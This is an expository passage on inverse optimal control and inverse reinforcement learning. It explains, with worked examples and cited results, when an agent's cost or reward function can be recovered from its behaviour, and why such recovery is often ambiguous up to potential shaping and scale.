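The agent wants the object's position x to be 0 but dislikes large movements v, so each step costs qx² + rv², where the weights q and r are positive. Costs are not discounted. The observer sees the control law v = −kx, which moves the object a fraction k of the remaining distance at each step. The inverse problem is to find q and r from k.

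Doubling the starting distance doubles every later position and control, which multiplies the total cost by four. The lowest total cost from x is therefore Px² for some number P, and the Bellman equation is

Px² = the minimum over v of qx² + rv² + P(x + v)².

The observed control v = −kx attains this minimum, so the derivative with respect to v is zero there:

−rk + P(1 − k) = 0, which gives P = rk/(1 − k).

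Substituting v = −kx in the Bellman equation itself gives

P = q + rk² + P(1 − k)².

Eliminating P from these two equations leaves

q/r = k²/(1 − k).

If the object covers half the remaining distance at each step, then k = 0.5 and q/r = 0.5. If it covers nine tenths, then k = 0.9 and q/r = 8.1, because moving that fast is optimal only when the cost weights position much more heavily than effort. The behaviour determines the ratio q/r but not q and r separately, and choosing their common scale only sets the units of the cost.

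The assumption is also testable. With k = 1.2, the object overshoots 0 by a fifth of the distance and still settles there. But the formula gives a negative ratio, so no positive weights make this control law optimal. An observer of this behaviour would have to reject either the form of the cost or the assumption of optimality.

### Equations from continuous actions

Here the observer obtained an exact ratio, whereas in the two-state example the policy gave only inequalities. The difference arises because v can be any number, so the agent could have chosen a control arbitrarily close to v on either side. If the total cost had a nonzero slope at the chosen v, a slightly larger or slightly smaller control would be better. The slope must therefore be zero, which gives an equation instead of an inequality.

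Suppose the agent could choose only between covering none, half or all of the remaining distance. If it always covers half, its total cost from x is (4q + r)x²/3. Covering all of it costs (q + r)x², so the observed choice is optimal only if q/r ≤ 2. Covering none is worse than covering half for every positive q. The observer therefore learns that q/r lies between 0 and 2. If the available fractions are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the range shrinks to about 0.36 to 0.67. As the spacing becomes finer, both bounds approach 0.5.

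But continuous actions alone don't solve the inverse problem. The observer gets one equation per position, while an unrestricted cost c(x,v) has a value for every action v at that position. For example, the cost (v + x/2)², a smooth version of the zero-one cost, is zero when the agent covers half the distance and positive otherwise. It makes the observed control optimal but implies that the agent doesn't care where the object is.

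### Cross terms and extra dimensions

The cost (v + x/2)² is also quadratic. Expanded, it is v² + xv + x²/4, and the only thing that separates it from Kalman's form is the *cross term* xv. If the observer allows cross terms, k = 0.5 is optimal for every cost of the form

v² + (1 − P)·xv + ((1 + P)/4)·x², for 0 ≤ P < 3.

P = 0 gives the cost that restates the policy, and P = 1 gives x²/2 + v², the answer from before. The family is easier to understand when written as

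(1 + P)·(v + x/2)² + P·x² − P·(x + v)².

The first term penalises departures from the observed control, and the other two are potential shaping with u(x) = Px², so this is the general formula for the feasible set, restricted to quadratic functions. The shaping adds up to the same total under every control law only if the object ends up at 0, so P can't be too large. At P = 3, for example, the cost is (v − x)², which is zero at every step for an agent that keeps doubling its distance from 0. Shaping changes the cross term, so ruling out cross terms fixes P at 1.

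The ban amounts to assuming that a push of a given size costs the same wherever the object is. This is reasonable for some systems, but not if, for example, the ground is steeper further out.

Adding state variables causes the same difficulty, even when the cost has no cross terms between state and control. With two state variables and one control, a linear control law v = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂ has two coefficients. A quadratic cost has weights on x₁², x₂², x₁x₂ and v², so the observer must determine three ratios from two coefficients. With ten state variables, there are 55 ratios and only 10 coefficients. An observer who drops the products of different state variables has two ratios to determine in the first case and 10 in the second.

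### Four attempts at recovery

Rouot and Lasserre tested a restricted family on continuous-time systems. Each candidate Lagrangian is the sum of a polynomial in the state and a polynomial in the control, with no cross terms. Both polynomials must be sums of squares, so neither can be negative. Two positive semidefinite matrices hold the coefficients, and the normalisation requires their traces, the sums of their diagonal entries, to add up to 1. This excludes L = 0, because the traces of such matrices add up to zero only if both matrices are zero.

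For each problem, they generated 500 states with the known optimal control at each. They then searched for the Lagrangian and certificate φ, a polynomial of limited degree, that gave the smallest error ε. The observed trajectories are within 2ε of optimal for this Lagrangian.

| Problem | True Lagrangian | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system, quadratic cost, fixed end time | 2x₁² + 0.5x₁x₂ + x₂² + v² | Exact when φ has degree 10 |
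| Leaving a disc, cost on position and speed | ‖x‖² + ‖v‖² | Exact when φ has degree 2 |
| Leaving a disc in minimum time | 1 | Approximate, and dependent on the family |
| Brockett integrator, minimum time | 1 | Approximate, or a meaningless formula |

The degree of φ matters because φ has to approximate the true value function. In the first problem, a φ of degree 4 gave the cost 0.78x₁² + 0.82x₁x₂ + 2.11x₂² + 1.12v², with ε = 0.07, which gets the relative weights of the two state variables badly wrong. At degree 10, ε fell to 0.0000045 and all four coefficients were right. The agent in this problem has a fixed end time, so its control law changes as the end approaches. This provides more equations than a constant control law, which by the count above wouldn't determine the three ratios.

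In the third problem, a point moves through a disc at a speed of at most 1 and has to reach the edge. If only time matters, it should head straight outwards at full speed. But this is also optimal if the cost per unit of time is ‖x‖, the distance from the centre, or ‖x‖², or any higher power, as Rouot and Lasserre prove. When the family contained only terms in the control, they recovered something close to a multiple of 1 + v₁² + v₂², which is constant at full speed and so amounts to minimum time. When they also allowed terms in the position, a φ of degree 2 led to an approximation of ‖x‖, and a φ of degree 12 led to ‖x‖² exactly. The control law was the same throughout, so the differences in the recovered cost came from the family and the degree, both of which the observer chose.

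The Brockett integrator is a standard test system with three state variables and two controls. With squares of the controls in the family and a φ of degree 14, the result was 0.323 + 0.338v₁² + 0.339v₂², again close to minimum time, with ε = 0.044. Adding fourth powers changed the answer to

(1 − v₁² − v₂²)², with ε = 0.

This is the conserved-quantity type of solution described earlier. It is zero whenever the point travels at full speed, and it has no physical meaning, as Rouot and Lasserre acknowledge. The trace constraint can't exclude it, because its coefficients aren't zero.

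Their introduction describes the Lagrangian as exactly recovered in all four cases, which overstates the last two results. A small ε is only weak evidence that the chosen family contains the true Lagrangian, though they suggest that it validates the family. In the Brockett results, the meaningless formula fitted perfectly and the nearly correct one did not.

An earlier method by Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre used a much larger family and added a penalty that favours Lagrangians with few terms. According to Rouot and Lasserre, its main drawback in practice is that nobody knows beforehand what penalty size will recover the true Lagrangian. Ng and Russell's λ has the same problem.

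### What a consistent estimator converges to

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the right answer as the amount of data grows. In *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) give a method for continuous states and actions and prove that it is consistent. The method assumes that the true cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as the square of a position or of a control. It chooses the weights and a function u to minimise the average slack along the recorded trajectories while keeping all the slacks non-negative. Approximating the slack and u by polynomials makes this a convex program, which can be solved without getting stuck in a local minimum.

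Zero weights with u = 0 would again make every slack zero. Wang and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the slacks under the true cost integrate to at least 1 over all states and actions, and by imposing the same inequality on the estimate. They also assume that the agent has some chance of starting near every state. This completes the previous argument about normalisation, because u must then equal V* everywhere when the cost is trivial. For a non-trivial true cost, the number 1 only sets the units.

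By the theorem, the average slack of the recorded actions under the estimated cost tends to zero as the polynomial degrees and the number of trajectories grow, so the observed behaviour becomes optimal for that cost in the limit. The weights converge to the true ones, up to scale, only if no other combination of features fits the same policy. Wang and colleagues give a simple case where this condition fails. Never applying any control is optimal for both the cost a², where a is the control, and the cost a⁴. If both are among the features, no amount of data can determine their weights. They leave to future research which features avoid this problem.

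So the estimator is consistent for a member of the feasible set, and whether that member is the true cost depends on the features. The inferred cost can be useful even when it isn't the true one. Wang and colleagues report that, on an inverted pendulum, a controller based on the inferred cost handled new situations and errors in the dynamics model better than one trained to copy the recorded actions. A cost built from sensible features can evidently carry over to new conditions better than a copied policy, though one system doesn't show how often this happens.

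In the follow-up *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026) allow for measurement errors in the recorded states and actions, provided the distribution of the errors is known. They exclude the trivial cost by assuming that, under the true cost, at least one action in one state is strictly worse than the best one. This assumption looks weaker than the earlier one but amounts to the same thing, since multiplying such a cost by a large enough number makes the slacks integrate to 1. Because it concerns only the true cost, the estimate still needs its own constraint. The follow-up no longer requires the start distribution to cover every state, so the zero cost is guaranteed to be excluded from the estimates only if the agent could reach every state by some sequence of actions.

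Wang and colleagues tested the method on a linear system with two state variables, one control and the cost q₁x₁² + q₂x₂² + rv². In each of 100 trials, they drew the three weights at random and generated 256 trajectories of ten steps, with measurement errors of standard deviation 0.05. They then rescaled the true and estimated weight vectors to unit length and compared them. The errors in q₁ averaged 0.0004 with a standard deviation of 0.0065, and those in q₂ averaged −0.0005 with a standard deviation of 0.0115. The estimates are accurate because the cost has two unknown ratios and the agent's control law has two coefficients. A weight on x₁x₂ would add a third ratio, and a range of costs would then fit the same trajectories.

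## Agents that choose at random in proportion to value

The choices of an exactly optimal agent show which action costs less in total, but little about how much less. People are less consistent. A commuter with two routes to work sometimes takes the slower one, and does so more often if it's only slightly slower. If the observer knows how the frequency of a choice depends on its cost, they can use the frequencies to estimate how much the costs differ.

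### The entropy-regularised agent

The usual model gives the agent a small preference for randomness. The entropy of its choice in state s is −Σ π(a|s)·log π(a|s), summed over actions a, with natural logarithms. The entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, log k, if it takes all k actions equally often. An entropy-regularised agent minimises the expected discounted sum of each step's cost minus λ times that step's entropy, where λ > 0.

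Let V(s) now stand for the lowest such total from state s, entropy included, and let Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ·E[V(s')] as before. In state s, the agent chooses probabilities m(a) that minimise

Σ m(a)·[Q(s,a) + λ·log m(a)].

To find the minimum, let Z = Σ exp(−Q(s,a)/λ) and p(a) = exp(−Q(s,a)/λ)/Z. Then Q(s,a) = −λ·log p(a) − λ·log Z, and the quantity to be minimised becomes

λ·Σ m(a)·log(m(a)/p(a)) − λ·log Z.

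The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between m and p, which is never negative and is zero only if m = p. The agent therefore chooses m = p:

π(a|s) = exp(−Q(s,a)/λ) / Z, and V(s) = −λ·log Σ exp(−Q(s,a)/λ).

The second formula replaces the Bellman equation. Its right-hand side is a "soft minimum", which lies between the smallest Q and the smallest Q minus λ·log k. If no action value changes by more than some amount, the soft minimum doesn't either. Repeated substitution therefore converges as it did for the ordinary Bellman equation, and exactly one function V solves the new one. Putting the two formulas together gives

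π(a|s) = exp((V(s) − Q(s,a))/λ).

As λ approaches zero, the agent becomes exactly optimal. As λ grows, it chooses more and more uniformly.

Economists derive the same formula without assuming that the agent prefers to act randomly. In dynamic discrete choice models, the agent is exactly optimal, but the observer cannot see part of its cost. For example, Harold Zurcher might hear a strange noise from an engine and replace it early, but the observer's records contain only the mileage. To represent the hidden part, the model subtracts a random shock ε(a) from the cost of each action at each step. The shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, with P(ε(a) ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−t/λ)).

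The agent takes the action with the largest ε(a) − Q(s,a). For λ = 1, the probability density that this quantity equals t for action a and is below t for every other action is exp(−t − Q(s,a))·exp(−Z·exp(−t)). Integrating over t gives exp(−Q(s,a))/Z, the same probability as before. If the shocks are shifted to have mean zero, the two models also have the same action values, as Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, so they cannot be distinguished using any record of states and actions.

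### What the frequencies measure

For two actions a and b in the same state, V(s) cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) = λ·log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)).

If λ = 1 and the agent takes action a four times as often as action b, then b is worse by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the agent were exactly optimal, the same data would imply that the two actions were equally good, whatever the ratio.

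The zero cost fits only the uniformly random policy, rather than every policy, because it makes all action values equal. Other trivial costs also fit only that policy, because under them the agent has only its entropy to optimise. An observer who sees the agent choose actions with unequal frequencies can rule out all of these costs without a special constraint.

The zero-one cost that restates a deterministic policy also no longer fits every agent. In the two-state example with λ = 1, the cost w = 1, x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1 implies that the agent takes the observed action 73 per cent of the time in each state, so it fits only an agent with those frequencies.

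### Every cost that fits

Cao and colleagues describe exactly which costs remain. Suppose that the observer knows λ, the environment and a policy π that gives every action a positive probability. In cost form, their Theorem 1 states that π is the agent's policy exactly when

c(s,a) = −λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s')]

for some function v of the state. Any v will do, and the v in the formula is the agent's value function.

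To prove one direction, suppose the agent with cost c follows π. Taking logarithms in the formula for the policy gives Q(s,a) = V(s) − λ·log π(a|s). Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives the theorem's formula with v = V.

For the other direction, choose any v and define c by the formula. Then c(s,a) + γ·E[v(s')] = v(s) − λ·log π(a|s), and the soft minimum of this over actions is

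−λ·log Σ exp(−v(s)/λ)·π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so V = v, and the agent's policy is exp((v(s) − Q(s,a))/λ) = π(a|s).

As with exactly optimal agents, any cost that fits the policy is a trivial cost plus surcharges. But here the observer knows each surcharge, −λ·log π(a|s), so the cost is determined up to potential shaping.

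With n states and k actions, the cost has nk unknown entries. The policy provides n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining n degrees of freedom are the values of v. With ten states and four actions, the observer has 30 equations for 40 unknowns.

Suppose that the agent in the two-state example takes the observed action in each state with probability 0.8, and that λ = 1. Since −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and −ln 0.2 = 1.61, the costs that fit are

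w = 1.61 + v(1)/2, x = 0.22 + v(1) − v(2)/2, y = 0.22 + v(2)/2, z = 1.61 + v(2) − v(1)/2.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the cost of each action −λ·log π(a|s). An agent with this cost has the same value in every state, so it can ignore the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods in machine learning implicitly make a similar choice, because they assume an action's probability depends only on its immediate cost. These methods still reproduce the behaviour, because any choice of v does.

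Because the theorem allows every policy with positive probabilities, a good fit is again no evidence that the agent is optimising anything.

### The unit of cost

Exact optimality left the scale of the costs open, and the formula above determines it only relative to λ. Doubling both the costs and λ doubles the action values, so Q/λ and the policy stay the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore sets λ to 1 and expresses all costs in units of λ, as is standard in both fields.

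This makes it hard to compare agents. If one commuter takes the faster route 80 per cent of the time and another takes it 95 per cent of the time, the second may care more about time or may be less erratic. The observer can tell which only with outside information, such as a toll in dollars that shows what one unit of λ is worth to each commuter.

Once λ is fixed, the spread of an agent's choices can determine the scale of its cost function, which its average behaviour does not. In Kalman's problem, the fraction k of the distance covered at each step determined only the ratio between the weights on position and effort. Cao and colleagues show that an entropy-regularised agent in such a problem chooses its control from a normal distribution. If the variance is σ², then Q rises by λ/(2σ²) times the squared deviation from the average control. When the cost has no cross term, a share 1 − k of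 that rise comes from effort and the rest from later costs. The weight on effort is therefore λ·(1 − k)/(2σ²), so for the same λ and k, an agent whose control varies less has larger weights on both position and effort.

### When costs depend only on the state

The observer needs a further assumption to remove the n free numbers. One candidate is that the cost depends only on the state. Under this assumption, the frequencies of the agent's choices determine the difference c(1) − c(2), whereas a deterministic policy that moves from state 1 and stays in state 2 showed only that c(1) ≥ c(2).

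In the two-state example, the agent can reach either state from either state. If actions themselves cost nothing, being in state 1 differs from being in state 2 only in the cost of the current step, so V(1) − V(2) = c(1) − c(2). Choosing state 2 as the next state instead of state 1 saves half of this, because γ = 0.5. The frequencies show that the saving is ln 4. Therefore

c(1) − c(2) = 2·ln 4 ≈ 2.77.

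A constant added to both costs remains undetermined, since it changes no choice.

The assumption that cost depends only on the state can also be tested. If it holds, the agent faces the same choice of next state in both states, so it must choose state 2 equally often from each. Suppose instead that it moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.8 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.9. The first probability requires a cost difference between the states of 2·ln 4 = 2.77 and the second requires 2·ln 9 = 4.39, so no state-only cost fits both.

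An observer might then add a fixed cost for moving, the same in either direction. This makes the agent more willing to stay in either state, which is the observed pattern. Solving the two equations gives a moving cost of (ln 9 − ln 4)/2 ≈ 0.41 and c(1) − c(2) ≈ 3.30. The revised model fits exactly, but it has as many unknowns as equations, so the observer can't test it with these data.

For a general environment, Cao and colleagues show that a state-only cost fits exactly when some v satisfies

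λ·log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ·(E[v(s')|s,b] − E[v(s')|s,a])

for every state and every pair of actions. These are n(k − 1) independent conditions on n unknowns, so most policies fail the test when there are more than two actions. If a solution exists, the cost is identified up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for all actions. Otherwise some other function could be added to v without affecting any choice.

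When transitions are deterministic, this condition has a simple form. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The cost is identified up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. In the example, states 1 and 2 are linked because the agent can reach both in one step from state 1.

A worker leaves home each morning for one of two sites and returns each evening. The two sites are linked to each other but not to home. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to the cost of being at home and subtracting 2 from the cost of being at each site doesn't change any of the worker's decisions. An observer can tell from the worker's choices which site is better, but not whether either site is better than home.

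Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used machine-learning method, relies on the state-only assumption. It trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's recorded transitions from those of an imitator, and trains the imitator to produce transitions that the classifier can't distinguish from the agent's. One part of the classifier's score is intended as the reward and another as shaping. Kang shows that even when training succeeds completely, the score as a whole equals log π(a|s), which an observer could have obtained by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. The split into reward and shaping is justified only under conditions that include a state-only reward, deterministic transitions and sufficient links between states.

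### Fixing the cost of one action

Economists usually approach the problem differently. In 1993, Hotz and Miller used choice probabilities to recover differences in action values, and Magnac and Thesmar built on their work. According to Kang, the latter pair showed that two utility functions that lead to the same choice probabilities differ only by potential shaping. Cao and colleagues published the counterpart theorem almost two decades later. To remove the ambiguity, Magnac and Thesmar fixed the utility of one reference action in each state.

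Suppose that the reference action a_s is known to cost zero in every state s. For that action, the formula for the costs that fit becomes

v(s) = λ·log π(a_s|s) + γ·E[v(s')|s,a_s].

This equation has the same form as the one for the total cost of a policy that always takes the reference action and incurs λ·log π(a_s|s) each time. It therefore has exactly one solution v, so the n assumed costs make up for the n missing equations. Substituting v in the formula gives every other cost.

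van der Laan and colleagues generalise the method by fixing an average cost in each state instead of the cost of one action. The weights in the average come from some reference policy. A policy that always takes one action gives the economists' normalisation, while equal weights allow the observer to require that the costs in each state add up to zero. The average can also come from data. If someone has recorded actual costs for actions drawn from the reference policy, their averages can pin down v.

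Kang calls the reference action "a normalization, not a restriction". This description is correct for the original environment, because for every policy with positive probabilities, some cost satisfies the normalisation and fits the policy. It is misleading if the observer wants to predict behaviour after the environment changes. The table compares three assumptions, all of which reproduce the observed frequencies of 0.8 exactly. The last column gives the probability of using *stay* in state 1 after the two actions there swap effects, so that *stay* leads to state 2.

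| Assumption | w | x | y | z | Probability of *stay* in 1 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying costs zero | 0 | −2.77 | 0 | 2.77 | 0.006 |
| Moving costs zero | 0.92 | 0 | −0.92 | 0 | 0.42 |
| State-only, with c(2) = 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The prediction therefore depends on which action is the reference. Fixing one action's cost in every state is an assumption about the agent that the observer needs to justify. An outside option, such as buying nothing, may plausibly cost nothing in every state. Other cases are less clear. For Rust's bus engines, for example, Kang treats the replacement cost as known in advance, while van der Laan and colleagues mention it as a typical parameter for economists to estimate.

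#### Questions that need no normalisation

In the original environment, the three costs in the table give the same difference in total cost between any two policies, because they differ only by shaping. Under each of them, staying in state 1 forever costs 2.77 more in total than moving to state 2 and staying there. An observer can therefore use −λ·log π(a|s) as if it were the true cost and still get the right difference between any two policies, as van der Laan and colleagues prove.

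This result allows some useful predictions. If a streaming service removes an option from its menu, the remaining options lead where they did before, so the observer can predict the agent's new choices and how much worse off it will be. The same holds if the agent becomes more or less random. But the result holds only for the original transition probabilities and discount factor. Data from a second environment or discount factor can supply the missing information about v, as the next section explains.

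### A known deadline

Another way to learn v is to observe how behaviour changes as the last decision approaches. Suppose that the agent makes T decisions, its cost function is the same at every step, and nothing follows the last decision. The last choice then depends only on immediate costs, while earlier choices also depend on later costs. Comparing earlier choices with the last one separates immediate costs from later ones.

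In the two-state example, suppose an agent with λ = 1 and the first agent's costs (w = 2, x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1) makes two decisions. At the last decision, it moves from state 1 with probability 0.73 and stays in state 2 with the same probability. The log odds are 1 in both cases, so w − x = 1 and z − y = 1. At the first decision, it moves from state 1 with probability 0.82, which gives log odds of 1.5. The additional 0.5 is the discounted benefit of facing the last decision in state 2 instead of state 1, and the benefit before discounting is 1. Since the two actions' costs differ by 1 in both states, this benefit must equal the difference between the lower-cost actions, so x − y = 1. The observer has recovered all four costs up to an additive constant, without assuming anything about a reference action.

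The second agent, with x = 3, already differs at the last decision, when it moves from state 1 with probability only 0.27.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues studied which MDPs allow this kind of recovery in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their result covers deterministic transitions, and Cao and colleagues extend it to random transitions and to any known terminal cost. Their Theorem 4 uses two conditions:

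- From the starting state, every state is possible at the time of the last decision.
- The agent's possible action sequences lead to sufficiently varied visits. For each sequence of T actions, list the expected discounted number of visits to each state. With n states, n of these lists must be linearly independent.

If both conditions hold and some time-constant cost fits the policy, the policy at every step determines that cost up to a constant. If only the first condition holds, the cost remains ambiguous.

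The second condition comes from counting equations. The last decision determines the cost except for one unknown number per state, which is that state's value at that time. For any fixed sequence of actions, the soft Bellman equations give the value of the starting state as a known quantity plus the sum of these unknowns, each multiplied by the number of visits to its state. The starting value is the same for every sequence, so n sequences with independent lists of visit counts give enough equations to find the unknowns up to a constant.

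In the example, the lists with two decisions are (1.5, 0) for staying in state 1 and (1, 0.5) for moving to state 2. These are independent, so two decisions are enough. In general, for deterministic transitions, it is enough that the agent can stay in the starting state and that T is at least one more than the number of steps needed to reach the furthest state.

A deadline doesn't help identify the cost for the worker who alternates between home and a site, because there is never a time when all three places are possible. Adding 1 at home and subtracting 2 at the sites still changes nothing. Cao and colleagues give a similar example in which one of the two sites leads to the other instead of home. Round trips can then take either two or three steps, so all three places eventually become possible at the same time, and a horizon of seven is enough to identify the cost.

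A long recording of one agent is not enough for these results, because the policy is different at every step. The observer must see many runs from start to finish. The agent must also know the deadline, and its costs must not change as the deadline approaches. A student who works harder the night before an exam may be responding to the approaching deadline or may find studying less unpleasant that night.

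### Costs that change over time

If the cost can be different at every step, the ambiguity returns in full. The formula for the costs that fit then has a separate function v for each step, with v = 0 after the last one:

c_t(s,a) = −λ·log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − γ·E[v_{t+1}(s')].

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, study this problem on a grid of 25 cells with five actions and 50 steps. The cost has 6,250 entries, and the policy leaves 1,250 dimensions free. They consider two assumptions about how costs vary.

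The first is that costs change rarely, so the observer should look for the cost with the fewest switches. A greedy algorithm finds it exactly, although problems of this type are usually hard to solve exactly. The algorithm starts at the end and extends the last interval backwards for as long as a single constant cost fits, then begins a new interval. Checking whether a constant cost fits only requires solving linear equations.

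This gives the fewest switches only if the test for an earlier interval does not depend on which cost the algorithm chose for a later one. Shaping ensures this. If the values at the end of an interval change by h(s), adding h(s) − γ·E[h(s')] to the cost at every step of the interval restores the fit and keeps the cost constant over the interval. Shehab and colleagues' proof adjusts the cost only at the final step, which would introduce a switch, but the shaping argument supports the same conclusion.

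They tested the algorithm on ten random reward functions with five switches each and measured agreement with the true intervals using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing.

| Data | Agreement | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 trajectories | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 trajectories | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 trajectories | 0.39 | 1.1 |

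The algorithm needs a lot of data for a grid of only 25 cells because the observer must estimate separate action frequencies for each cell at each step, and the logarithm magnifies errors in the probabilities of rare actions. To allow for these errors, the algorithm accepts costs that fit within a tolerance. With less data the tolerance is wider, so the algorithm accepts longer intervals and misses real switches.

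The second assumption is that the cost at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features, with weights that vary over time. A matrix whose columns are the costs at each step therefore has low rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute. Their test used one feature for a home cell and another for a water cell, and the recovered features closely resembled the true ones. But a low-rank matrix doesn't determine its features uniquely, and they aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them. The comparison therefore shows that a suitable pair of features exists, but not that an observer who doesn't know the true features could find it.

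Their transfer test avoids this problem. They inferred costs in the open grid and used them to predict behaviour in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with cells that are hard to leave. The scores are log-likelihoods of the true agent's new behaviour, so higher is better.

| Prediction based on | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
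| Reward inferred with the rank assumption | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copy of the old policy | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Method that assumes a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The rank assumption gave a score close to the best possible in both grids. In three of the four other comparisons, an inferred reward predicted worse than copying the old policy. The true reward did have two features in this test, so the result shows that a correct assumption helps but gives little evidence about what happens when the assumption is false.

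### From counts to estimates

With finite data, the observer has only an estimate of π. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to obtain confidence intervals in this case for quantities such as the total cost of a policy under a normalised cost. The obvious method, which is to estimate the policy and the transition probabilities with flexible machine-learning models and substitute the estimates in the identification formulas, can produce intervals that contain the true value less often than they should. This is because such models smooth the data, and the resulting bias can be larger than the random error.

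The estimator adds a correction, averaged over the recorded transitions, that cancels the bias to first order. The remaining bias depends on products and squares of the models' errors, so the estimate can still be accurate when the models converge fairly slowly. Under the paper's conditions, the final error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories, with the smallest variance that any regular estimator can achieve. The intervals do not account for mistakes in the normalisation, the discount factor or the choice model, which are all taken as given.

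Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study costs that are weighted sums of known features, with a finite horizon. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of trajectories, and that no method can do substantially better when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct. They scale the error in each direction by how strongly that direction affects the fit to the agent's behaviour. If some combination of the features amounts to potential shaping, an error in that direction adds nothing to the measured error and may not shrink as the observer collects more trajectories.

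## Observing several environments, discount factors or agents

More recordings of an agent in the same environment only improve the estimate of its policy, so they can't remove ambiguity that remains when the policy is known exactly. A recording from a different environment can remove some of it if the agent has the same cost function in both, because that function must then lie in the intersection of the two feasible sets.

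If the observer knows that w = 2, y = 0 and z = 1, the policy observed in the original two-state environment is consistent with any x between −2 and 4, so it doesn't distinguish the earlier agents with x = 1 and x = 3. With the deteriorated passage, where one attempt in four succeeds, trying costs 1.6·x in total and staying costs 4. An agent that keeps trying therefore has x ≤ 2.5 and one that gives up has x ≥ 2.5, so observing this second environment is enough to tell the two agents apart.

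Repeating this with other success probabilities helps only for some values of x. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, trying costs 2x/(1 + q) in total, so the agent gives up when x exceeds 2(1 + q). As q varies from 0 to 1, this threshold varies from 2 to 4. An observer who can change only q can therefore locate an x between 2 and 4 as precisely as they like, but cannot distinguish x = 1 from x = 1.5.

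Even with access to every environment, an observer of exactly optimal agents can't learn the scale of the costs or a constant added to all of them, because neither affects which policies are optimal. In the example, the observer could find the numerical value of x only because they already knew the other three costs.

### Measuring a cost with gambles

Amin and Singh prove that a state-only cost can be determined up to scale and an added constant, provided that the true cost isn't constant and the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities. The experimenter picks an environment, sees an optimal policy for it, and uses that policy to pick the next environment.

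Suppose that three absorbing states, which the agent can never leave, cost 0, m and 1 per step, with m between 0 and 1. Setting the lowest cost to 0 and the highest to 1 only fixes the additive constant and the units. In a fourth state, the agent chooses between an action that always leads to the state with cost m and one that leads to the state with cost 1 with probability p and to the state with cost 0 otherwise. The expected discounted costs from the next step on are m/(1 − γ) for the first action and p/(1 − γ) for the second, so the agent chooses the first if m < p and the second if m > p.

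The experimenter starts with p = 0.5. If m is 0.3, the agent takes m. It gambles at p = 0.25 and takes m again at p = 0.375, so the experimenter can conclude that m lies between 0.25 and 0.375. Each environment halves the interval, so after ten it is narrower than 0.001. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility measures utility with the same kind of gamble, and also leaves the scale and the additive constant undetermined.

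Amin and Singh put the choice in the intermediate state itself, where the agent can either stay or gamble. A single environment can then test all the intermediate states at once, each with its own p. The experimenter must first find the states with the lowest and highest costs, using a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs off the states, and in each pair the agent can stay or switch to the other state. This is the two-state example with state-only costs, where moving from 1 and staying in 2 showed that c(1) ≥ c(2). Each round halves the number of candidates.

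With d states and a permitted error of ε, the whole procedure takes a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε). For ten states and an error of 0.001, it takes at most 18: four to find the lowest-cost state, four to find the highest-cost state, and ten for the gambles. No method could do much better with two actions per state. A policy for ten states carries at most 10 bits, and specifying the eight intermediate costs to within 0.001 takes about 80 bits, so at least eight environments are necessary.

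### When the experimenter can only build walls

Amin and Singh themselves say it is unrealistic for an experimenter to influence an agent's environment arbitrarily. The agent would also have to know each new p before choosing, and a single mistaken choice would exclude the true m from every later interval. Their more practical examples are a psychologist who rearranges a mouse's maze and an engineer who asks a driver to cross several kinds of terrain.

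In a maze, distance can partly replace the probability p. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 can settle at a place with reward 10 or at a place with reward 1, and gets nothing elsewhere. It should walk up to ten extra steps for the larger reward, but not eleven, because the ratio of the smaller reward to the larger is 0.1, which lies between 0.8¹¹ (about 0.086) and 0.8¹⁰ (about 0.107). An experimenter who doesn't know the rewards can move walls and see where the agent settles, and so learn that the ratio is between 0.086 and 0.107. This comparison can't narrow the range further because distances are whole numbers.

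To choose from a fixed collection of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the one whose least informative outcome would remove the most volume from the feasible set. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy to guarantee nearly the same reduction in volume. The guarantee is weaker when there are many states, because a large reduction in volume can leave each reward almost as uncertain as before. With 100 unknown rewards, for example, narrowing each one's range by 4.5 per cent removes 99 per cent of the volume.

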